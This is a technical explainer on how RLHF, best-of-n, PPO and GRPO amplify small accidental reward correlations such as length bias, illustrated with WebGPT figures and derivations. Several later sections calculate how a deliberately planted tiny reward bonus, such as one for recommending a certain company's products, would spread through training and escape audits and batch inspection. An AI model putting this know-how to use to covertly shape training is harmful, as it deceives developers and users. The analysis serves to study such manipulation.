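# How RLHF magnifies small accidental reward correlations such as length bias

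## How preference labels become model behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually prefer the resulting answers, but the training can also change them in ways nobody asked for. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used WebGPT, a public set of 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. The raters had picked the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the language model was trained against a reward model built from those comparisons, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

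The link between length and reward can weaken or strengthen at each of the several steps between the 55.7% and the 230 tokens.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The base policy is the model before reward training begins.

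In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early RLHF paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original poster. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. The labels were noisy even under close supervision. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

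A label of this kind carries very little information because it records which answer was preferred but not why. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer recommends a polite apology and drafts one. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. Zeng and colleagues read the preference as one for politeness and professionalism, which seems right, but the preferred answer is also more than twice as long and contains a template.

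To turn many such labels into a numerical score, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

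The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit it by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labeled pairs. This pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, and pushes hardest on pairs the model currently gets wrong.

If a reward model's only input were which of the two answers is longer, and the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in its data, the best fit would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. This is a small advantage, since a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. A real reward model receives the whole text, and any feature that helps predict the labels can move its score. The loss doesn't distinguish features that raters cared about from features that happened to accompany them. An incidental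 correlation is a link between a feature and the reward that nobody intended.

### From a score to a policy

In the standard procedure, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes, developers then freeze the reward model and use it to train the policy. Because the reward model doesn't change, the policy trains against the same incidental correlation throughout this training. Stiennon and colleagues also allowed for repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers.

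The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

training reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the base policy. The penalty is large when the policy makes an answer much more likely than the base policy did. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be meaningful. Neither reason has much to do with length or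 any other particular feature. The penalty restrains every departure from the base policy, wanted or unwanted. The ideal trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward.

Real training only approximates that solution, and developers have several ways of going about it.

Stiennon et al. and Singhal et al. both used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The algorithm samples answers from the current policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of a second network, the value function. It then makes tokens more likely where the result was better than predicted and less likely where it was worse. Clipping removes the incentive to move beyond a narrow band around the policy that produced the batch. Because the band moves with each new batch, clipping limits the size of each step but not how far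 the policy can move over the whole of training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each answer is therefore scored relative to the others in its group.

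Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the base policy as the reference point. The objective is the same as in RLHF with a KL penalty, but the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

Best-of-n sampling requires no training. It draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Singhal and colleagues tried this with length as the reward. They kept the longest of eight answers to each WebGPT prompt, which raised the average length from 100 tokens to 141. This shows roughly how much longer answers can get by selecting from the base policy's ordinary variation. The PPO-trained model's answers averaged well over 141 tokens.

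Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of what developers do after the first stage of training, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He also notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models turn the KL penalty off entirely. Those runs have no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem still gets no reward, however long it is.

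### Labels, scores and outputs

A feature such as length can be measured at three points along this route, and Singhal and colleagues measured it at all three.

| Where | What the number describes | Length on WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Share of pairs in which raters picked the longer answer | 55.7% |
| Reward scores | Correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.72 |
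| Outputs | Average answer length before and after PPO | 100 and 230 tokens |

These are three different kinds of quantity. The first, a 5.7-point lean, and the last, a 130% increase, have no common unit, so their ratio doesn't measure how much training magnified the lean. A claim of amplification, meaning that a feature appears more often or more strongly after optimization, needs to state the units of both the cause and the effect.

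A stronger preference for length in the labels also does not always produce a stronger one in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other datasets, one of technical questions and one of synthetic dialogues. WebGPT's labels favored longer answers least often of the three (the other two did so 59.6% and 63.1% of the time), but its reward scores correlated most strongly with length (the other correlations were 0.55 and 0.67). Its answers also grew the most, although it would have seemed the least worrying case from the labels alone.

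The middle number, a correlation of 0.72, means that reward follows length closely, but it doesn't show how many reward points an extra hundred tokens adds. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the reward gap is more useful. This is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it, on the same prompt. The optimizer works with reward points, so one can use a reward gap in a calculation with β, but using a correlation requires also knowing the spread of the rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, so a study of it may report only labels and outputs.

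Many papers report a fourth figure, the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to another model's. It is a poor substitute for measuring outputs because the judge is often a language model, and such judges tend to favor longer answers. Longer answers can therefore raise the win rate just as they raised the reward.

### Accidents as natural experiments

Nobody working on WebGPT set out to reward length, so the case resembles what other sciences call a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly as an event outside the researcher's control that splits a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. According to *Questioning the application of risk of bias tools in appraising evidence*,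 researchers discover such events rather than design them.

The classic case is the physician John Snow's work on cholera in nineteenth-century London. Two water companies supplied a patchwork of districts, one drawing from the Thames below the sewage outfalls and the other from above them. Snow could compare the death rates without having assigned anyone's water supply. A recent case is Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, which took effect in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions there with those in England, which had no such policy.

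In language model training, the treatment is an incidental correlation in the reward, and the outcome is the change in the policy's answers. A natural amplification experiment is a training run whose reward contained such a correlation and after which someone measured the policy's behavior.

The analogy has two weaknesses, one of which is the lack of random assignment. Some authors reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases where exposure was as good as random. Craig, Campbell and colleagues don't restrict it this way, partly because "as good as random" is hard to define. *Natural Experiments* (Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2017) still treats selective exposure as the central difficulty, because the exposed group may differ from the unexposed one in ways that themselves affect the outcome.

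In preference data, length is almost certain to be correlated with other qualities that raters prefer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied language-model judges and found that longer answers tended to contain more information, and that answers with more information won more often. When an answer was lengthened by repeating it three times, which added no information, it lost to the original more often than it won. At least part of length bias is therefore a preference for what usually accompanies length. Stiennon and colleagues had encountered the same problem earlier. They used only posts with short reference summaries to keep length from affecting the results, but their trained models still wrote longer summaries. When they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to the human-written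 ones dropped by about 5%, though their largest model still won roughly 65% of the time.

Reports usually compare one model before and after training, without a control run, so they can't separate the effect of a reward correlation from the effects of everything else in the training. A suitable control would be a second run with the same base policy, prompts and settings, and a reward model free of the correlation but otherwise as good. Singhal and colleagues went further than a before-and-after comparison. In one WebGPT run, they tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, and average length reached only 120 tokens, which is good evidence that the strength of optimization matters. In other runs, they replaced the learned reward with one based on length alone, which is nearly the opposite of a control that removes only the length correlation. Training runs can be repeated, so when a control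 is missing, the reason is usually cost, or that the developers were building a product and had no reason to run one.

Published cases are probably also skewed toward dramatic ones, because researchers have little reason to write a paper about an incidental correlation that caused no visible change in behavior.

Accidental reward correlations such as length bias matter beyond making answers too long, because they may help predict what a small, deliberate reward bonus would do. For example, someone with access to a training run could add a little extra reward for answers that recommend a certain company's products, when no evaluation checks for such recommendations.

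Such a bonus is added directly to the reward score, bypassing the labels, so the relevant comparison is with reward gaps rather than the 55.7%. Longer answers are often more informative, so the rest of the reward also favors them. A product recommendation may get no such help, and may lower the answer's score on other grounds. However, a designer can make the bonus consistent, whereas an accidental correlation has many exceptions. And if nobody measures the behavior, nobody will correct it partway through training.

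How well accidental reward gaps predict the effects of deliberately planted ones depends on whether a gap's origin matters. The optimizer receives only the reward, with no information about its origin. If the size of the gap, the KL coefficient and the behavior's frequency in the base policy explain most of what happened in the accidental cases, a planted gap of the same size should have about the same effect. But if answers grew longer mainly because of other qualities that came with length, the accidental cases are a poor guide to planted gaps.

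## What amplification means and how to calculate it

Calculating amplification requires a number, g, that measures the feature in a single answer. For length, g is the number of tokens. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, g is 1 or 0, so its average is the share of answers with the feature. Amplification is the average of g under the trained policy minus its average under the base policy, on the same prompts.

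Machine learning researchers also use "bias amplification" for cases where the cause and effect are easier to compare. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites image classifiers that amplified correlations between gender and activity beyond their rates in the training data. The rates in the training data and in the classifier's predictions are of the same kind, so one can subtract the training rate from the prediction rate.

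The WebGPT figures have no such common unit, so "a 5% bias became a 130% increase" doesn't describe an amount of amplification. The 130% also depends on how long the base policy's answers were. If they had averaged 200 tokens instead of 100, and training with the same labels had added the same 130 tokens, the increase would have been 65%, half the supposed amplification.

Answers with a feature can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward than answers without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that when a reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the gap between the two average rewards equals the average of log[P/(1−P)], where P is the probability that a given answer with the feature beats a given answer without it. Suppose that all answers without the feature score the same, and that 90% of the answers with the feature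 beat them 60% of the time, while the other 10% beat them only 1% of the time. Answers with the feature then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 points lower, because the lopsided losses weigh heavily in an average of log-odds.

It is therefore safer to start from reward points than from labels.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the training objective is the policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy:

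J(π) = (average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Now consider a policy π₁ that multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities still sum to 1:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = average of exp(r/β) under π₀

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log[π₁(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the base policy cancel, which leaves

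J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π₁)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π₁ is the single best policy. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives the result from this property alone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows a more common derivation, which sets the derivative of the objective to zero with a Lagrange multiplier. The formula is much older than RLHF. Dymetman notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists used it in the 2000s, and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

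Because Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, it drops out when one compares two of them:

π₁(a)/π₁(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Rewards affect the optimal policy only through their differences divided by β. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every reward by some number c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Whether a β of 0.04 is strong or weak therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can also lead to different policies, because the optimum depends on the sizes of the reward differences.

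### The covariance theorem

The reweighting formula describes whole answers, while amplification concerns one feature of them. Shapira and colleagues connect the two. (They write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the formulas here are converted.) For any bounded feature g and any prompt,

average of g under π₁ − average of g under π₀ = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. By the reweighting formula, the average of g under π₁ is the base policy's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/β), divided by Z. The feature therefore becomes more common or stronger if it tends to accompany large values of exp(r/β) in the base policy's answers,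 and less so if it tends to accompany small ones, whatever the cause of the association.

When the reward differences are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the theorem reduces to a simpler approximation:

shift ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β

This form applies to weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, at any optimization strength, the average of g changes as 1/β grows at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the current optimum, rather than under the base policy. The weak form uses only the starting slope of the curve of average g against 1/β, so it works well as long as that slope stays roughly constant.

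For a feature that answers either have or lack, let p be the base rate, m₁ the base policy's average of exp(r/β) among answers with the feature, and m₀ the same average among answers without it. The theorem becomes

new rate − p = p(1−p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Rearranging gives a version that is easier to use:

new odds = old odds × m₁/m₀, where the odds are p/(1−p)

In the weak form, the shift is roughly p(1−p) times the reward gap, divided by β. The factor p(1−p) is the feature's variance under the base policy. It is largest when half of the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do, since reweighting can change the feature's frequency only if the base policy produces both kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with a user's false belief. If the base policy nearly always gives the correct answer whatever the user believes, p(1−p) is close to zero and there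 is almost no amplification.

### A bonus for a feature with a 5% base rate

Suppose 5% of the base policy's answers to a prompt recommend a certain product, and each recommendation earns a bonus of 0.1 reward points. Let β be 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' main WebGPT run. If the rest of the reward has the same distribution with and without a recommendation, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12.2. Multiplying the old odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, by 12.2 gives new odds of 0.64, so the recommendation rate rises from 5% to 39%.

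The weak form is inaccurate here because a bonus of 0.1 isn't small relative to a β of 0.04. Their ratio is 2.5, so the weak form gives a rise of 0.0475 × 2.5, or about 12 percentage points, instead of 34. The error is larger with a base rate of 50%, where the weak form gives a rise of 62.5 points, to an impossible 112.5%.

The same bonus has very different effects depending on the base rate and on how one reports the change:

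| Base rate | Rate at the optimum | Rise in percentage points | New rate ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.1 | 12 |
| 5% | 39% | 34 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 92% | 42 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 | 1.05 |

The odds rise by a factor of 12.2 in every row, so the log-odds always rise by 2.5, which is the bonus divided by β. For a feature of this kind, the change in log-odds therefore doesn't depend on the starting point. The bonus would seem to hardly affect rare features if measured in percentage points, but to affect them most if measured in ratios of probabilities.

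The assumption about the rest of the reward matters when we compare the result with the base policy. If recommendations also make answers worse, and the reward model scores them lower for it, m₁/m₀ will be smaller than 12.2 and could fall below 1. But if we compare two optima on the same prompt, one with the bonus and one without, the odds of a recommendation differ by a factor of exactly e^2.5 whatever the rest of the reward is, because the bonus multiplies the weight of every answer that earns it by the same factor.

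This calculation applies to each prompt separately, so using an average base rate can give the wrong result. If every prompt has a base rate of 5%, the bonus raises the average to 39%. If half of the prompts have a base rate of 10% and the other half zero, the average is also 5% at first but rises to only 29%. If the model always recommends the product on 5% of prompts and never does on the others, the average stays at 5%.

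### A reward slope for length

Length takes many values, so what matters is how many reward points each extra token adds. Suppose the lengths of the base policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the reward rises by 0.001 points per token. An answer 100 tokens longer than another then scores 0.1 points higher.

The reweighting adds 0.001 · L/β to the log-probability of a length L. The logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, and adding a straight line to a parabola moves its peak without changing its width. The distribution therefore keeps its standard deviation of 50, and its mean moves by the slope times the variance, divided by β:

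0.001 × 50² / 0.04 = 62.5 tokens

In this case the weak form is exact, because the covariance between length and reward stays the same as the mean moves. The shift depends on the square of the standard deviation of length. A base policy with twice the standard deviation would shift by 250 tokens under the same reward and β. A slope measured on one model's answers therefore doesn't carry over to another model unless their answer lengths vary by a similar amount.

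Lamparth and colleagues give the version for several features. If the features are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is linear in them with slopes c, their means shift by Σc/β. A feature that the reward ignores can therefore shift too, if it is correlated with one that the reward depends on. Suppose the number of examples in an answer has a correlation of 0.5 with its length, and the reward depends only on length. Length rises by 62.5 tokens, or 1.25 standard deviations, and the number of examples rises by half as many standard deviations, 0.625. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the reward model favored examples.

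Real answer lengths can't be negative and often have a long right tail, which can change the result completely. Suppose the standard deviation is still 50 tokens, but the probability of a length L falls off as e^(−L/50), as in an exponential distribution. The reweighting multiplies this probability by e^(0.025·L), or e^(L/40), which grows faster than the probability falls. Z is then infinite, and no best policy exists. Dymetman's derivation requires a finite Z, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper limit. Capping answer length would limit the reward here, but answers would then cluster near the cap instead of growing by 62.5 tokens.

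Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs allow a rough check of the formula. Tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 should have cut the added length to a third, but the added length fell from 130 tokens to 20, less than a sixth. A long right tail could produce this pattern, although two runs aren't enough to identify the cause.

### The same calculation for best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of an answer, meaning the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. For best-of-n to return y, one draw must be y and the other n − 1 must score no higher, which happens with probability U(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies y's base probability by n · U(y)^(n−1), as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also finds. Shapira and colleagues obtain the shift in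 a feature by the same argument as before:

average of g under best-of-n − average of g under π₀ = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

This is exact except when there are ties. It describes a sampling procedure rather than the goal of a training run, so it doesn't depend on whether training converged.

If 10% of answers have a feature, and those answers are spread evenly across the top half of the reward ranking, their average quantile is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for all answers. The covariance is therefore 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.025. With n = 2, the shift is 2 × 0.025 = 0.05, so the rate rises from 10% to 15%. With n = 4, it reaches 18.75%. As n grows, the rate approaches 20% but never exceeds it, because only one in five answers in the top half has the feature.

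A small bonus has much less effect here than in the KL-regularized optimum. In the product example, suppose the rest of the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A bonus of 0.1 points moves an answer only slightly up the ranking, and best-of-8 raises the rate of recommendations from 5% to about 5.7%. Even if the bonus were large enough to rank every recommendation above all other answers, the rate would rise only to 34%, the chance that at least one of eight draws contains a recommendation.

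*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two weightings. Setting them equal shows that best-of-n matches the exponential optimum for a reward of β(n−1) · log U. This substitute reward levels off at zero for the top answer, so a top answer that scores far above the rest gets no more reward than one that scores slightly above them.

Best-of-n also stays close to the base policy. According to *BoNBoN*, its answer gets a higher reward than a single draw from the base policy n/(n+1) of the time, at a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 8, the win rate is 89% and the KL divergence is 1.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL formula is an upper bound when answers are discrete. For example, if the base policy has only two equally likely answers, the KL divergence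 can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

### When the average reward gap has the wrong sign

Under weak optimization, a feature becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Under strong optimization, the feature may not become more common even then, because the exact result depends on how m₁ compares with m₀. These are averages of an exponential of the reward, so a few very high-scoring answers can dominate them.

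Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this happens. Every answer with the feature has a reward of 1. Answers without it usually have a reward of 0, but a small fraction have a reward above 1. Let that fraction be 1% and their reward 2. The average reward without the feature is then 0.02, so the reward gap is 0.98 in favor of the feature. If half of the base policy's answers have the feature, the optimum changes with β as follows:

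| β | Share of answers with the feature at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |

The feature first becomes more common as optimization strengthens. Once β drops below about 0.22, it becomes less common than it was at the start and soon almost vanishes, even though the average reward gap stays at 0.98. Conversely, a feature with a negative average gap can spread if a few of the answers that have it score extremely well.

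These rare answers are easy to miss in an audit. About half the time, a sample of 64 answers without the feature would contain none of them, and so no sign that a reversal was possible. Best-of-n can miss them too, because it can return only answers it has drawn. In this example, best-of-8 raises the feature's share to 96%, and the share doesn't fall back below 50% until n reaches about 140. A best-of-8 test would therefore give the wrong direction for a training run at β = 0.1 that reached its optimum.

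The rare high scores may also be mistakes by the reward model. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small average error on the base policy's answers doesn't guarantee a good policy, because exponentiating the reward magnifies mild errors where the reward is high. For the same reason, a prediction of the shift can be wrong even if the estimate of the average reward gap is accurate.

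### What the formulas assume

The exact formulas for training assume a fixed reward, a run that reaches its optimum, and a policy that can take any form. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates these conditions, and in their experiments they tested the direction of the shift rather than its size.

Many training programs rescale the reward model's scores, so the reward can change during training even if the reward model is frozen. In PPO, developers often divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues show that this amounts to multiplying β by that standard deviation, which changes as the policy changes. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. For a version without clipping and with very large groups, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) finds that the optimum uses the standardized reward in the exponential. In the product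 example, if the rewards had a standard deviation of 2 points, the bonus of 0.1 would act like 0.05, and recommendations would reach 16% instead of 39%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the bonus would act like 0.2, and recommendations would reach 89%. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a non-exponential weighting for GRPO, but it also finds that the penalty counts for less as the policy concentrates on a single answer. Predicting a shift under GRPO therefore requires knowing how widely the rewards vary, as well as the bonus and β.

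If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through, a single calculation no longer covers the whole run. The new labels might correct the correlation or strengthen it.

The assumption of full convergence matters most for small bonuses. PPO and GRPO optimize substitutes for the exact objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, and developers may stop a run long before it converges. By the derivation above, a policy's shortfall on the objective is β times its KL divergence from the optimum, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also proves. In the product example, if the bonus were the only reward, the optimum would score 0.013 points higher on the objective than the untrained base policy. A run that ended within 0.013 points of the optimum might therefore not have increased the recommendations at all.

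Training can also fall short of the optimum when the rest of the reward has a realistic spread. If that spread is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the optimum at β = 0.04 has an average reward 25 standard deviations above the base policy's, at a KL divergence of about 312 nats. If the run instead stops at 10 nats, and the policy there resembles the optimum for some larger β, that β would be about 0.22. The odds of a recommendation would then rise by a factor of 1.6 instead of 12.2, and the rate would go from 5% to about 8%. The optimization in such a run is much weaker than the β in the configuration file would suggest, and the KL divergence that the policy reached is a better guide to its strength.

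Incomplete training usually makes a shift smaller than predicted, but it can also reverse it. In the example with rare high-scoring answers, a run at β = 0.1 that seldom sampled those answers would make the feature more common, even though the optimal policy almost eliminates it.

Finally, the formulas treat each prompt separately, as if training could set the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and can represent only some of the possible policies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes training as a search for the policy the model can represent that is closest to the ideal optimum, as measured by KL divergence. That policy might show the feature more or less often than the ideal one, and the formulas don't indicate which. They also predict no shift on any prompt where the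 feature earns no extra reward, directly or through a correlation. This prediction can be wrong when prompts share parameters. For example, a model that learns to recommend a product in answers about cooking may start to recommend it in answers about travel, where the recommendation never earned a bonus.

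## When a bonus can be tiny and still decide the outcome

A KL penalty limits the effect of a small bonus. At a β of 0.04, a bonus of 0.01 raises the log-odds of a behavior by 0.25 at the optimum, which takes the behavior from 1% of answers to about 1.3%. But some training runs have no KL penalty, and some rescale rewards in ways that cancel the size of the bonus. In such runs, a bonus of 0.01 can have as much effect as a much larger one if answers with the behavior earn it consistently.

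### Training without a KL penalty

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained language models on mathematics problems for 300 steps with a KL coefficient of zero. To analyze their method, they used an idealized update usually called mirror descent, in which each new policy maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous step's policy, rather than from the base policy. The solution is the same reweighting formula as for the KL-regularized optimum, with the previous step's policy in place of the base policy and a step size η in place of 1/β. Training applies this formula again at every step. If answers with a behavior earn a bonus b and otherwise score the same as answers without it, each step adds η·b to the behavior's log-odds. With η = 1 and b = 0.01, the log-odds rise by 5 after 500 steps, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the behavior's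 rate from 1% to 60%. A single optimum with a β of 0.002 would give the same result, and this equivalent β keeps falling as training continues. Halving the bonus would double the number of steps needed to reach 60%, but it wouldn't lower the rate that the behavior eventually reaches.

Ordinary policy gradient methods are much slower while the behavior is rare, because they learn only from answers that the model actually produces. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds. The average bonus per answer is p·b, where p is the current rate of the behavior, and the slope of this average with respect to the log-odds is b·p(1−p). At a rate of 1%, p(1−p) is about 0.01, so each step moves the log-odds only a hundredth as far as mirror descent would. With the same η and b as before:

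| Steps | Mirror descent | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 60% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.1% |
| 11,000 | over 99.99% | 61% |

The policy gradient run takes about 9,500 of its 11,000 steps to get from 1% to 10%. Someone who checked the model after 1,000 steps would probably conclude that the bonus had no effect.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove this slowdown. For pass/fail rewards, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that the division multiplies the average update by a factor between 2(G−1)/G and √(G−1), where G is the group size. For groups of eight, the factor is between 1.75 and 2.65, far too small to offset a hundredfold slowdown. Real optimizers don't exactly match either column of the table, but a rare behavior should still start slowly.

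### Random errors average out

The calculations so far use average rewards, while a real run sees a limited number of noisy ones. Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it would for a test that half of the answers pass, and is unrelated to the behavior. To see the bonus in the data, one could compare the average reward of answers with the behavior to that of answers without it. For n answers, the standard error of the difference is

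0.5 / √(n · p(1−p))

At a base rate of 5%, the standard error falls to 0.01, the size of the bonus, after about 53,000 answers. The bonus equals two standard errors after about 210,000. The number of answers needed is proportional to the inverse square of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.001 would need a hundred times as many.

Each step of Dai and colleagues' GRPO runs used 256 prompts with eight answers each, or 2,048 answers. In a run of that size, the standard error for one step would be about five times the bonus, so nobody could find the bonus by inspecting a single batch. Over all 300 steps, or 614,400 answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.003, less than a third of the bonus.

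In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. Random reward errors that average zero leave the expected update unchanged, and the upper bound on the variance they add is inversely proportional to the number of samples. A systematic error shifts the expected update, however many samples are used, unless it adds the same amount to every answer. The shift depends on how the average error changes as the policy changes, and a constant error has the same average under every policy.

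The proof treats errors as random only if they are independent of what the model wrote. A frozen reward model's errors usually depend on the text, because one that overrates a phrase will do so every time. Many errors that look like noise across a dataset therefore act like small bonuses and penalties during training.

The behavior's effect on the task reward is just as consistent as the bonus. If recommending a product makes one answer in a hundred fail a test worth 1 point, the average loss is 0.01, which cancels a bonus of 0.01. A tiny bonus can decide the outcome only if the behavior barely lowers the rest of the reward.

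### Ties in GRPO

A behavior loses no task reward when answers with and without it score the same on the task. Pass/fail rewards often produce such ties. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers in a group right 43% of the time.

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct and one also earns a bonus of 0.01. That answer's reward is 0.00875 above the group's average, and the standard deviation of the group's rewards is about 0.0033. GRPO divides the first number by the second, so the answer's advantage, which scales its update, is about 2.6. A bonus of 1 would make both numbers a hundred times larger and give the same advantage. The other seven answers each get an advantage of about −0.38, even though they are also correct.

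The exact advantage depends on the code. It is about 2.5 with the sample standard deviation, which *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is one millionth, as in that paper, it halves the advantage only when the bonus shrinks to about three millionths of a point.

In a mixed group the same bonus does very little. If four of the eight answers are correct and one of them earns the extra 0.01, its advantage is only 0.02 higher than those of the other correct answers. In the tied group the difference is about 3.0, roughly 150 times as large. Shrinking the bonus therefore weakens its effect in mixed groups but not in tied ones, where the effect depends on how often the bonus separates otherwise equal answers.

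Several papers describe the same cancellation with other small reward terms. *LEAD* (2026) shows that a length penalty acts at full strength in groups where every answer is correct, whatever coefficient the developer chose. Groups where every answer is wrong are also tied, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) finds that a length penalty there can set off a runaway loop. According to *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), the coefficient also cancels when all answers agree and only an auxiliary reward differs. If the auxiliary rewards are identical too, every advantage is zero, so a bonus that all eight answers earn has no effect on that group's update.

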